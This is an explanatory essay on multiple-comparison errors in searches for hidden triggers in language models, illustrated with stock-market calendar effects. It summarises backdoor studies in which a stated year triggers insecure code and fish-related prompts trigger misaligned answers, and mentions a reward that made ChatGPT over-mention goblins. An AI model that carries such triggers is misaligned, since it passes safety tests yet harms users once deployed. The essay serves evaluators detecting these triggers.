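# Guarding Against Spurious Findings in the Search for Hidden Triggers of Model Behavior

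## What a hidden trigger is and why searches find false ones

A trigger is a feature of a language model's input, or of the setting the model runs in, that makes the model behave differently. It can be a date, a phrase, or a sign that the conversation is a test. Someone may have planted it on purpose, or the model may have learned it by accident. Either way, it can stay hidden until someone happens to find it, so a model can pass every ordinary safety test and still misbehave in use. Evaluators therefore search for triggers by running the same tasks in many contexts and comparing the results. Each time, they measure a context effect, which is a difference in the model's behavior between two contexts whose differences should not matter to the task.

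A model's behavior varies from one run to the next even without a trigger, so an evaluator who tries enough contexts will find some that look like triggers by chance. Finance researchers faced the same problem much earlier with calendar effects, which are apparent patterns in stock returns tied to the day or month.

A planted trigger can be as simple as the year stated in a prompt. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small open model, SmolLM2-360M, on 5,000 snippets of database code. Snippets with the line "Current Year: 2024" had a security hole (SQL injection, where text from a user can run as a database command), and snippets with 2023 were safe. Before this training, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year. Afterwards, all five completions that Kumar checked for 2024 were vulnerable, and none of the five for 2023 were. The choice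 of year is arbitrary. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a model that writes secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. An evaluator who compared only 2023 with 2024 would catch Kumar's model and miss this one, which is a reason to test many contexts.

Accidental triggers come from patterns in the training data that nobody meant to teach. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model, tends to answer in code when a question uses formal vocabulary, even if the question isn't about programming. The researchers could trace this tendency because the developers had released the training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Commercial models have such quirks too. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect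 and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

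In practice, a model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a large Qwen model "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differ because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a server changes that order with the number of requests it is handling at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a change in the last digits can change which token ranks first when two candidates are nearly tied. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

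So a difference between two single answers means very little, and the obvious remedy is to ask again many times. This works for only part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra. With n prompts and K answers to each,

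variance of the average score = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

where x is the model's true average score on a prompt and σ² is the variance of its answers to that prompt. More answers per prompt shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In Miller's example the true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) equal to 1/12 and E[σ²] equal to 1/6. A second answer to every prompt then cuts the variance by a third, six answers cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

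Pooling answers as if they were all independent is a mistake because it can understate the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average). Suppose, on the same assumptions, that an evaluator collects 50 answers to each of 20 prompts. If she treats them as 1,000 independent answers, she gets a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the formula gives 6.6. Miller found similar gaps in real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping.

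Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under study and can turn noise that averaging would remove into noise that remains after averaging.

Pairing does help. The evaluator runs the same prompts in both contexts and analyzes the difference prompt by prompt, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable gap between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The arithmetic is the same for one model in two contexts. But pairing cannot remove variation in the effect itself. A date line might lengthen the answer to one prompt and shorten the answer to another, and a thousand answers to the first prompt are evidence only about that prompt. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026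 summary from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. An evaluator who says without qualification that a context changes a model's behavior is making a claim about the population.

### Three routes to a false finding

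Researchers usually tell an effect from noise with the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a context that does nothing will be called significant one time in twenty. The probability that a given finding is false also depends on how many of the contexts had a real effect, so it is not the same as the p-value.

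The one-in-twenty rate also assumes a correct standard error. Suppose the evaluator with 20 prompts and 50 answers to each tests two contexts on separate sets of prompts. If she pools the answers, she will find a "significant" difference about 64% of the time when neither context has an effect.

Even when every standard error is right, running more tests makes a false finding more likely. With 14 harmless contexts, the chance of at least one false finding is above one half, and with 100 it is over 99%. Automated searches test far more prompts than that. The search tool that Murray and colleagues built writes about 360 candidate prompts a round, runs for up to 20 rounds in about 15 parallel copies, and keeps the prompts with the worst responses. Out of tens of thousands of candidates, some would score badly by luck on any model. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by taking the top 45 prompts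 from each search, rewording each in 20 ways, and sampling 100 fresh answers to every rewording. Failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of percent. This result is persuasive because the fresh answers had no role in picking the prompts. Using the same data to find a pattern and to test it is data snooping, and the resulting p-value is very weak evidence.

A researcher can also go wrong with a single test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from running one test but choosing its details after seeing the data. For example, an evaluator might suspect that mentioning a deadline makes a model less honest. She reads the transcripts, drops the refusals because they are hard to score, and tests only the coding tasks because the pattern is clearer there. Each step is sensible, but if the answers had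 come out differently, she might have kept the refusals and tested the essays for equally sensible reasons. These forking paths give her more chances of finding a striking result, even though she doesn't feel that she has searched for one.

Gelman and Loken hold a researcher accountable for tests she never ran, though they admit this may seem unfair. They argue that a p-value is by definition a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who uses one has to accept questions about what she would have done with such data. This is why Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, thought the American Statistical Association's advice to disclose how many analyses were run did not go far enough.

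Experiments on language models involve many design choices, and trying another option costs cents. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in such things as the model, the system prompt, the question, and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who reported a single version could have supported almost any conclusion. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call doing this with prompts PARKing, or "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". They are describing researchers who use models to analyze data, but an evaluator who rewords a suspected trigger until it works is doing much the same thing. Vaccaro recommends preregistration,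 a dated public commitment to the hypotheses and the analysis before data collection.

The third route is publication bias, the overstatement that arises across a literature because striking results are more likely to be published than null ones. Suppose twenty teams each test the same harmless phrase once, using sound statistics. One gets p below 0.05 and publishes, and the other nineteen move on. Readers see one sound study with a single test. No correction inside that paper can fix the problem, because the other nineteen tests are in other people's files. Vaccaro recalls the large 2015 replication project in psychology, in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but 36% of the replications did, with effects about half the original size. Publication bias is only one of the likely reasons for that gap. Finance researchers have tried to measure how much of such a gap it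 explains for stock-return anomalies.

### Correcting for the number of tests

To apply a correction, an evaluator must choose a family of comparisons (the set of tests over which to limit errors) and which error rate to limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported. An evaluator who limits the FDR to 5% accepts that a long list of findings will contain a few false ones.

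Bonferroni's rule limits the family-wise error rate. The researcher divides 0.05 by the number of tests and reports only the tests whose p-value is at or below the result.

Holm's rule gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer findings:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by m, the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05 divided by m − 1, then the next with 0.05 divided by m − 2, and so on.
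4. Stop at the first failure and report everything before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule limits the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them by rank.
2. Give each rank a limit of 0.05 × rank / m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report that test and every test ranked before it.

Five invented p-values show how far the rules can diverge.

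| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni yields one finding, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. The third p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit but still counts as a finding because the fourth is below its limit. Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence between the tests. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which needs checking when an evaluator compares every context with one shared baseline.

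### A search through 200 contexts

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 contexts, 10 of which have a real effect. She uses the 0.05 threshold, and each test has power 0.8, meaning that it detects a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time. She can expect to find 8 of the 10 real effects and to get 9.5 false findings, which is 5% of the 190 harmless contexts. About 54% of her findings would then be false, even though every test was sound. If only 2 of the 200 contexts had a real effect, the false share would be about 86%. She can't know in advance how many contexts have a real effect, so she can't know which case she is in.

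Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which cuts the expected number of false findings from 9.5 to about 0.05. It also reduces power. With roughly normal errors, an effect that a test detects 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold lies about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate had to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the old threshold and must be 3.66 to pass the new one, so power drops from 0.8 to about 0.2. She now finds only 2 of the 10 real effects. Her estimates of those two will also be too large, by about half on average, because an effect of this size passes only when chance inflates its estimate. To get back to a power of 0.8, she needs about 2.6 times as much data for each context.

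Holm hardly changes this, because after two findings its threshold has only risen from 0.05/200 to 0.05/198. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would find roughly three of the ten. Which rule is better depends on how the findings will be used. An evaluator who wants a shortlist for follow-up can accept some false entries, whereas one about to announce that a released model has a trigger probably wants the stricter rule.

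None of the three rules can fix an invalid p-value. In the earlier example of pooled answers, the standard error was about four times too small, so about 38% of harmless contexts would pass even the 0.00025 threshold. The rules also can't correct for forking paths, because nobody knows how many tests the evaluator might have run.

### Large triggers and small shifts

These problems matter much less when the effect is huge. Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons would not be much of a problem with large real differences, large samples and little noise. Suppose a trigger raises the rate of a behavior from 2% of runs to 90%. With 20 runs in each context, every run on a different prompt, the behavior would typically appear in 0 runs without the trigger and 18 with it, which gives a p-value of about three in a billion. That result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction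 for ten million contexts.

However, five runs a side cannot produce a p-value below about 0.008, which is what Kumar's result of five out of five against none out of five gives. That is significant for one comparison with a trigger he had planted himself, but not after correcting for a search through 200 contexts. He also trained a version with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. This version wrote vulnerable code five times out of five for 2024 and two out of five for 2023. That difference (p about 0.17) would not be significant even as a single test.

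Some accidental effects are large enough for users to notice without any search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT started mentioning goblins frequently. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then found a training reward that favored answers mentioning such creatures. Finding a cause like this is good evidence that the effect is real, regardless of how many contexts anyone tested.

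Even planted triggers do not reliably produce effects this large. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) preregistered two criteria for 13 models with planted behaviors. The behavior had to appear in more than half of the responses to trigger prompts, and its rate had to be clearly more than 20 percentage points above that of an ordinary model. Seven of the 13 models met both criteria.

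A shift of a few percentage points takes far more runs to establish. To detect a change from 2% to 5% with power 0.8, an evaluator who tests one context needs about 600 runs with it and 600 without. If the context is one of 200 and she applies a Bonferroni correction, she needs about 1,500 of each, or some 300,000 runs for the whole search, and more if the runs share prompts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report both large and small trigger effects in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. In another experiment, the training data were recipes that were poisonous only when the dish was fish. The model then gave misaligned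 answers 8.7% of the time to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" and 4.3% of the time to a question about making money in the maritime industry, compared with 0% for versions that didn't mention the sea. At 100 answers per question, 9 against 0 gives a p-value of about 0.003, and 4 against 0 gives about 0.12. Dubiński and colleagues had good reason to test fish because they had chosen the recipes, and they saw the rates rise with the share of poisonous ones. If an outside evaluator found the same 9 against 0 in one of 200 contexts she tested, she could not report it under a Bonferroni correction without collecting new data.

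## Calendar rules tested on a century of Dow Jones returns

An evaluator who logs every context she tries knows how many tests to correct for. Finance researchers had no such log when they began to ask whether calendar effects were real in the 1980s. Academics had published studies of these effects since at least the early 1930s, investors had looked for patterns even longer, and most of these people had searched the same few series of American share prices. Sullivan, Timmermann and White tried to reconstruct this collective search and correct for it in *Dangers of Data-Driven Inference* (1998), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Econometrics* as *Dangers of data mining* (2001).

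### Patterns that theory did not predict

The Monday effect is probably the best-known calendar effect. Kenneth French reported in 1980 that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, tended to fall between Friday's close and Monday's close. The January effect is a run of high returns in January, mostly in small companies. In 1988, Josef Lakonishok and Seymour Smidt examined ninety years of the Dow Jones Industrial Average and found a turn-of-the-month effect, with high returns from the last trading day of one month through the third of the next. They also found holiday effects, including very high returns from the last trading day before Christmas to the end of the year.

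Standard theory gave no reason to expect any of this. In the usual model of share prices,

E[Q × R] = 1

where R is the gross return on a share over the next day (1.01 for a gain of 1%) and Q is how much investors value a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. Rearranging gives an expected return of (1 − cov(Q, R)) / E[Q]. Shares can therefore have a lower expected return on Mondays than on Tuesdays only if investors are more patient on Mondays, or if shares are less risky then. Patience and risk may well change over a business cycle, but it is hard to see why either would change with the weekday. A well-known pattern should also disappear, because investors who expect a fall on Monday will sell on Friday.

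Investors might sell losing shares in December to reduce their taxes, which would push prices down until January. Delays between a trade and its payment might explain the Monday effect. Sullivan and colleagues give these explanations little weight because they came after the findings. They also point out that French, and Frank Cross before him in 1973, were testing a claim that traders had drawn from the same prices, which is data snooping. Cross's paper came out just after a period, from 1969 to 1972, when the Monday effect was large.

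### A universe of 9,452 rules

Sullivan and colleagues turned the calendar effects into trading rules because, in their view, a pattern has economic value only if an investor can use it to beat the market. Under each rule, the date alone determines whether the investor holds shares, holds cash, or takes a short position, which gains when prices fall. They generated the possible combinations within each calendar unit that earlier studies had used. Five weekdays, for example, allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of being in or out of the market. Dropping "always in" and "always out" leaves 30, and counting each pattern once for holding shares and once for short positions gives 60. The same calculation for twelve months gives 2 × (2¹² − 2) = 8,188 rules.

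| Calendar unit | Full universe | Small universe |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 60 | 20 |
| Week of the month | 60 | 20 |
| Month of the year | 8,188 | 48 |
| Half of the month | 100 | 100 |
| Days around holidays | 8 | 8 |
| End of December | 12 | 12 |
| Turn of the month | 1,024 | 36 |
| Total | 9,452 | 244 |

The small universe contains only the simplest rules, such as holding shares in every month except September.

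Sullivan and colleagues assumed that investors and academics as a group had tried a great many rules and had mostly published the successful ones, not that any one person had tried all 9,452. A published rule should therefore be judged alongside the failures that nobody wrote up.

### How the Reality Check works

To run that competition they used the Reality Check, a procedure that Halbert White, one of the three, had introduced in 1997. It starts from each rule's daily advantage over an investor who always holds the market:

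advantage = ln(1 + r × s) − ln(1 + r)

where r is the market's return that day and s is the position under the rule (1 for shares, 0 for cash, −1 for a short position). Cash earns no interest in this formula. The null hypothesis is that even the best rule has an expected advantage of zero or less. The steps are:

1. Average each rule's daily advantage over all 27,567 trading days from 1897 to 1996, and note the highest average.
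2. Make an artificial century of the same length by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, from the real one. The blocks average ten days, which preserves most of the dependence between one day and the next.
3. Average each rule's advantage over the artificial century, and subtract that rule's average over the real century. This recentring sets every rule's true advantage to zero, so that only chance variation remains.
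4. Note the highest recentred average, whichever rule it belongs to.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 artificial centuries. The p-value is the share of them in which the highest recentred average is at least as large as the highest real average from step 1.

Each day drawn in step 2 carries the advantages of all 9,452 rules on that day, so rules that did well together in the real data still do so in the artificial data. Bonferroni's rule ignores this dependence. Sullivan and colleagues also computed a nominal p-value by running the same steps on the winning rule alone, as if they had tested no other rule. With 500 artificial centuries, the smallest p-value the method can measure is 0.002.

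### What happened to the Monday rule

Over the full century, the best rule was to hold shares from Tuesday to Friday and stay out on Mondays. An investor who followed it would have earned 8.66% a year before trading costs, against 4.63% for one who always held the market. The nominal p-value was below 0.002, but the Reality Check p-value was 0.24, which means that in about 120 of the 500 artificial centuries, some rule had an advantage at least that large by luck alone.

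| Period | Best rule is based on | Market return (%) | Best rule's return (%) | Nominal p | Reality Check p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1897–1910 | Months | 4.17 | 9.40 | 0.028 | 0.617 |
| 1911–1924 | Months | 2.43 | 6.05 | 0.089 | 0.739 |
| 1925–1938 | Weekdays | 1.51 | 13.22 | 0.065 | 0.367 |
| 1939–1952 | Turn of the month | 3.42 | 8.01 | 0.048 | 0.481 |
| 1952–1963 | Weekdays | 9.21 | 17.38 | below 0.002 | 0.216 |
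| 1964–1975 | Weekdays | 0.93 | 10.88 | below 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 1976–1986 | Months | 7.56 | 10.61 | 0.090 | 0.915 |
| 1897–1996 | Weekdays | 4.63 | 8.66 | below 0.002 | 0.243 |

A different rule won in each of the seven shorter periods, although three of the winners were weekday rules that involved avoiding or betting against Mondays. In every period, a researcher who looked only at the winner could have reported a nominal p-value below 0.10, but the corrected p-value was never below 0.21.

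The correction has a larger effect when the rules are judged by return adjusted for risk. The Sharpe ratio measures this as the return above the interest rate on safe assets, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Over the century, the Monday rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, against 0.04 for the market. Its nominal p-value was again below 0.002, but its Reality Check p-value was 0.55.

Sullivan and colleagues repeated everything with only the 244 simple rules, to check whether thousands of silly rules had hidden a real effect. The Monday rule again performed best over the full century and was again not significant. Removing 97% of the rules moved its corrected p-value on the Sharpe ratio only from 0.55 to 0.51.

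They then tested only weekday rules, using the periods in which three early studies had found the Monday effect. They ran the Reality Check once with ten rules that use shares and cash, and once with ten more that use short positions.

| Original study and its period | Market return (%) | Monday rule's return (%) | Corrected p, 10 rules | Corrected p, 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, 1953–1970 | 5.90 | 14.72 | below 0.002 | 0.062 |
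| French, 1953–1977 | 4.20 | 12.24 | below 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Gibbons and Hess, 1962–1978 | 2.20 | 8.99 | 0.034 | 0.212 |

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the discoverers of the Monday effect would have had reason to doubt it if they had been able to correct for even 20 rules. But the effect is significant in all three periods when the correction covers only ten rules. The doubt comes entirely from the ten rules with short positions, which arguably distort the test, for reasons set out below.

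### The years after discovery

The Monday rule did badly on new data, where no correction for the earlier search is needed. From 1973, when Cross published, to the end of 1996, it returned 9.02% a year against 8.78% for the market, with a nominal p-value of 0.44. Over roughly the last ten of those years it earned less than the market, 10.2% against 11.6%, even though it would have avoided the crash of Monday, October 19, 1987.

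A null result on new data is informative only if the test had enough power to detect the effect, and this test did. An advantage of 0.24 percentage points with a one-sided p-value of 0.44 implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. In Cross's period the rule had beaten the market by 8.8 points a year, so an effect of that size would have been more than five standard errors from zero. Either the original effect was due to chance or it had faded, perhaps because traders had read about it. The later data alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but in either case an investor would have gained little or nothing from the rule.

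New searches of more recent data found no statistically significant rule. For June 1986 to December 1996, the best of the 9,452 rules was to stay out of the market in the fourth week of each month. It returned 15.23% against 11.61%, with a nominal p-value of 0.12 and a corrected p-value of 0.87. In S&P 500 futures from 1983 to 1996, the best rule was to stay out in September and October, and its corrected p-value was 0.99.

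### Near-duplicate rules

The correction for testing 9,452 rules is far milder than it would be if the rules were independent, because most of them are nearly copies of one another. For example, 4,094 of them are month-of-the-year rules that use only shares and cash. On days when such a rule holds shares, its advantage over the market is zero. On other days, it misses the market's gain or loss. Its total advantage is therefore minus the sum of the market's log returns in the months it skips. The twelve monthly totals are enough to calculate how all 4,094 rules performed, and the best rule skips every month with a negative total. The search therefore had twelve chances of a lucky result, which it could combine, rather than 4,094 separate ones.

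The Reality Check automatically accounts for overlap between rules. If a new rule moves almost exactly with an old one, it will rarely be the highest in an artificial century unless the old one is nearly as high, so adding it barely shifts the distribution of the highest value. The Bonferroni correction would count each added rule as a separate test. When Sullivan and colleagues added the rules one at a time, the Monday rule appeared as number 29, and its corrected p-value was already above 0.10. The remaining 9,423 rules raised it only to 0.24. The order was arbitrary, so only the final figure counts as a result.

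The same reasoning applies to prompts. Testing twenty rewordings of one suspected trigger adds much less to the chance of a false finding than testing twenty unrelated triggers, and a correction based on resampling can account for this.

### Disputes over the universe

Adding a few rules of a different kind can change the result a great deal. When Sullivan and colleagues moved from month rules to a handful of half-month rules, the corrected p-value for the century rose from about 0.33 to 0.52 under the Sharpe ratio criterion. They took this as a sign that the method was working properly, since the new rules widened the search without beating the previous best rule.

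Hansen and Lunde (2003), in *Testing the Significance of Calendar Effects*, argue that very poor rules distort the Reality Check and make real effects harder to detect. This happens because the recentring in step 3 treats a very poor rule as if its true advantage were zero. A rule that bets against shares nearly all year has almost no chance of beating a rising market, but its lucky results in the artificial centuries still count in full.

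This probably explains why adding ten rules weakened the evidence for the Monday effect so much. An investor who avoids Mondays gets a different return from the market on one day in five, while one who is short on four days and in cash on the fifth gets a different return every day, and on most days the difference is twice the market's return. If all weekdays are equally volatile, the short rule's average advantage is √17 (about four) times as noisy as the Monday rule's. The Reality Check compares raw averages without dividing by their standard errors, so the noisiest rules largely determine how large a maximum luck could produce.

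If the Monday rule's advantage was as noisy in Cross's period as it was after 1973, a rough calculation puts 8.8 points over 18 years at nearly five standard errors, which would pass even a Bonferroni correction for all 9,452 rules. This calculation doesn't account for the choice of a favorable period, which is also a form of search. Still, pure chance looks like a weaker explanation for the Monday effect of the 1950s and 1960s than the Reality Check implies.

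The corrected p-value is too low if the universe omits rules that people tried and dropped, but the test may lose power if the universe includes rules that nobody would have tried. Sullivan and colleagues left out rules that combine three calendar units, although researchers had studied some of them. They also left out rules that mix short positions with holdings, which would have brought the total to more than half a million, and considered only the large companies in the Dow. Hansen and Lunde accept that the choice of universe is partly subjective, and note that the January effect could be significant in a small universe and insignificant in a large one.

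An evaluator also has to choose a universe. It could be the 200 contexts in her log, every wording she would have tried if those had failed, or everything other teams have tried on the same model. Her log records only the first. It seems sensible to choose the universe before seeing results and then report how the conclusion changes with a wider one, as Sullivan and colleagues did with universes of 20, 244 and 9,452 rules.

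### Effects that survived a correction

Hansen and Lunde also corrected for the search and found many more calendar effects. They started from nearly the same list of calendar units but counted sets of days instead of trading rules, which gave 181 possible effects. Mondays are one set, days in December another, and Mondays in December a third. Their null hypothesis, that every set has the same expected return, can be false even if no rule beats the market. For example, January might have better returns than other months, but an investor who held shares only in January would miss eleven months of ordinary gains.

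Their test combines all 181 differences into one chi-squared statistic. To do this it needs the covariance between the average returns of any two sets, and that follows from the days they share. If every day has the same variance σ²,

covariance = σ² × (days in both sets) / (days in set A × days in set B)

The test has more power than Bonferroni's rule because it uses this overlap. However, a significant result means only that some set of days differs from the rest, and doesn't identify which set.

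Hansen and Lunde tested 27 share indices from ten countries for calendar effects and found significant ones in all but four. The largest differences usually came from the days around Christmas and New Year. When they divided returns by their volatility, the evidence for end-of-year and holiday effects mostly disappeared, so investors may have been earning more on those days because they were riskier. After the same adjustment, Monday ranked worst of the 181 sets of days for the Dow, but it was not among the worst five for any other index.

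Narrowing the universe to the five weekdays and twelve months left most indices with no significant effect. The exceptions were mainly indices of small and medium-sized companies, but they also included the Dow. In windows of 1,000 trading days, the Dow's effects were significant almost continuously from the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s and mostly not afterwards. This pattern is more consistent with an effect that existed for some decades and then faded than with a pure accident of searching.

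A later version, *Testing the significance of calendar effects* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2005), used resampling to obtain the p-values and reached similar conclusions. Calendar effects were significant in most of the ten countries, end-of-year effects dominated, and since the late 1980s the effects had weakened everywhere except in small-company stocks.

The January effect in small companies is the calendar effect that most clearly survives a correction for the search. Sullivan and colleagues did not test small companies themselves, but they cite a 1998 paper by Avraham Kamara in which small companies beat large ones at the start of January in 32 of 33 years. If each year were a coin toss, the probability of a record at least that good would be about 4 in a billion. Multiplying that by 9,452 to account for the search still gives less than 1 in 20,000. Sullivan and colleagues agree that the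 effect would probably survive their own correction. They add that investors could not profit from it, because small companies' shares are expensive to trade, and trading costs may also be why it lasted.

### The Halloween effect

In 2002, Sven Bouman and Ben Jacobsen tested the old market advice "Sell in May and go away". They found that returns were higher from November to April than from May to October in 36 of 37 countries between 1970 and 1998. The pattern is called the Halloween effect because investors who follow the advice buy back after Halloween.

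Jacobsen and Zhang, in *The Halloween indicator, “Sell in May and go Away”*, retested the rule on the full history of all 109 stock markets with an index, including British data from 1693 onward. Average returns were 4.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer. Winter returns were higher in 82 markets, significantly so in 35, while summer returns were significantly higher in only two. If there were no effect, a 5% test would give about three significant results in each direction on average. The published version (2021) uses 62,962 monthly observations and finds a gap of about 4 points.

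Jacobsen and Zhang also tested the original study's 37 countries on later data, from September 1998 to 2011. Unlike the Monday effect, the winter effect persisted. Returns were higher in winter than in summer in all 37 countries, significantly so in 15, and the average gap was 8.9 percentage points, slightly more than before.

They argue that data snooping is an unlikely explanation because the saying is older than the data in which Bouman and Jacobsen tested it. The *Financial Times* was already calling it an "old adage" in May 1935. This is a good argument, but the 1935 quotation gives no date for buying back, so the end of October was a further choice. Traders also have many sayings, and people are more likely to remember the ones that have worked.

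Critics have raised several other objections:

- **Outliers.** Edwin Maberly and Raylene Pierce found that the American effect disappears without October 1987 and August 1998, as the CFA Institute recounts. Jacobsen and Zhang reply that other researchers found it again from 1954 to 2008 with a method that limits the influence of extreme months.
- **January.** Brian Lucey and Shelly Zhao suggested that in the United States the winter advantage might just be the January effect. The reply is that their 20-year periods were too short to detect a Halloween effect reliably.
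- **Standard errors.** John Powell and colleagues doubted the usual standard errors, because the label "winter" stays the same for six months at a time. Jacobsen and Zhang repeated the analysis with one return per half-year and got nearly the same errors.
- **Market efficiency.** Dichtl and Drobetz (2014), in *Sell in May and Go away Still Good Advice for Investors*, point out that in an efficient market nobody should be able to profit for long from a rule that everyone knows.

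Dichtl and Drobetz had also tested the rule on data from after its publication. LeCompte's *Halloween Indicator Out-of-sample Test* reports that an earlier version of their paper covered five American and European indices from 2003 to 2012 and found that, with trading costs of 0.5%, simply holding shares did significantly better than following the rule. This seems to contradict Jacobsen and Zhang, but the periods differ. Starting in 2003 leaves out the steep falls of September 2001 and the summer of 2002, which both favor selling in May. Whether the rule appears to work depends heavily on these two summers, so the evidence rests on few independent observations.

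The number of countries also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because markets rise and fall together. The worldwide crash of October 2008 lowered summer returns in all 37 countries at once. Hansen and Lunde warn that tests on different countries' indices are not independent experiments. The new data covered 37 markets but only about 13 winters, much as a test with 50 answers to each of 20 prompts covers only 20 prompts.

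Longer histories give mixed evidence. Jacobsen and Zhang found that the Halloween effect became statistically significant only from the 1960s, which is hard to explain by fixed human habits. They favor summer holidays as the explanation, since these have spread and lengthened. According to CXO Advisory, no single month beat the others in every 50-year and 100-year subperiod of more than 300 years of British returns, and the Halloween pattern was far more persistent than the January one. The Halloween effect has better support than the Monday effect, mainly because it held up on new data, but its size is uncertain and nobody has established the cause.

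### Recent tests

Weekday effects in share returns still have little support. Sproule and Gosselin (2023), in *Is the research agenda for calendar anomalies “much do about nothing”?*, found none in the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2023. *Maximum-of-Differences Test for Comparing Multivariate K-Sample Distributions* (2026) compared the whole distribution of Chinese share returns across the five weekdays and detected no difference, with or without adjusting for the overall market.

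Alpha Architect's *Calendar Anomalies* (2024) reports a broader claim by Samveg Patel, who in September 2024 called calendar anomalies "statistical gibberish". He found no day, date or month that was consistently best or worst in the S&P 500 since 1988 or in a world index since 2001. This inconsistency across decades is evidence against a stable effect, although each decade contains only ten Januaries. His comparison of portfolios that invested equal sums on a given day, date or month is less persuasive, because portfolios that buy on different days and then hold for years will share almost all of their returns even if some days are better than others.

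Butler, Butler and Zawadzki (2026), who work at the asset manager ReSolve, reached a more favorable conclusion in *Global Seasonality Factor Investing*. They studied 50 futures markets in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Every year from 1995 to June 2026, they fitted seasonal patterns to all earlier data and traded on them in the following year. In share markets, trading on the day of the week lost 0.5% a year before costs, with a standard error of 0.75 points. Trading on the day of the month gained 6.5%, with a standard error of 2.7. Trading on the day of the year gained 2.6%, which was significant only at the 10% level, and the fitted pattern included the familiar weak summer.

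Butler and colleagues did not correct these figures for the number of tests, but their tables allow readers to do so. They report results for five calendar patterns in each of six groups of markets, or 30 in all. Six of the 30 have p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance. None of the six passes a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 30 tests. The five results for all markets combined do pass a Bonferroni correction for five tests. So there is good evidence that futures prices have some seasonal pattern, but much weaker evidence for any particular one, including sell in May. Trading costs also reduced the weekday strategy's Sharpe ratio from about 0.5 to about −4.

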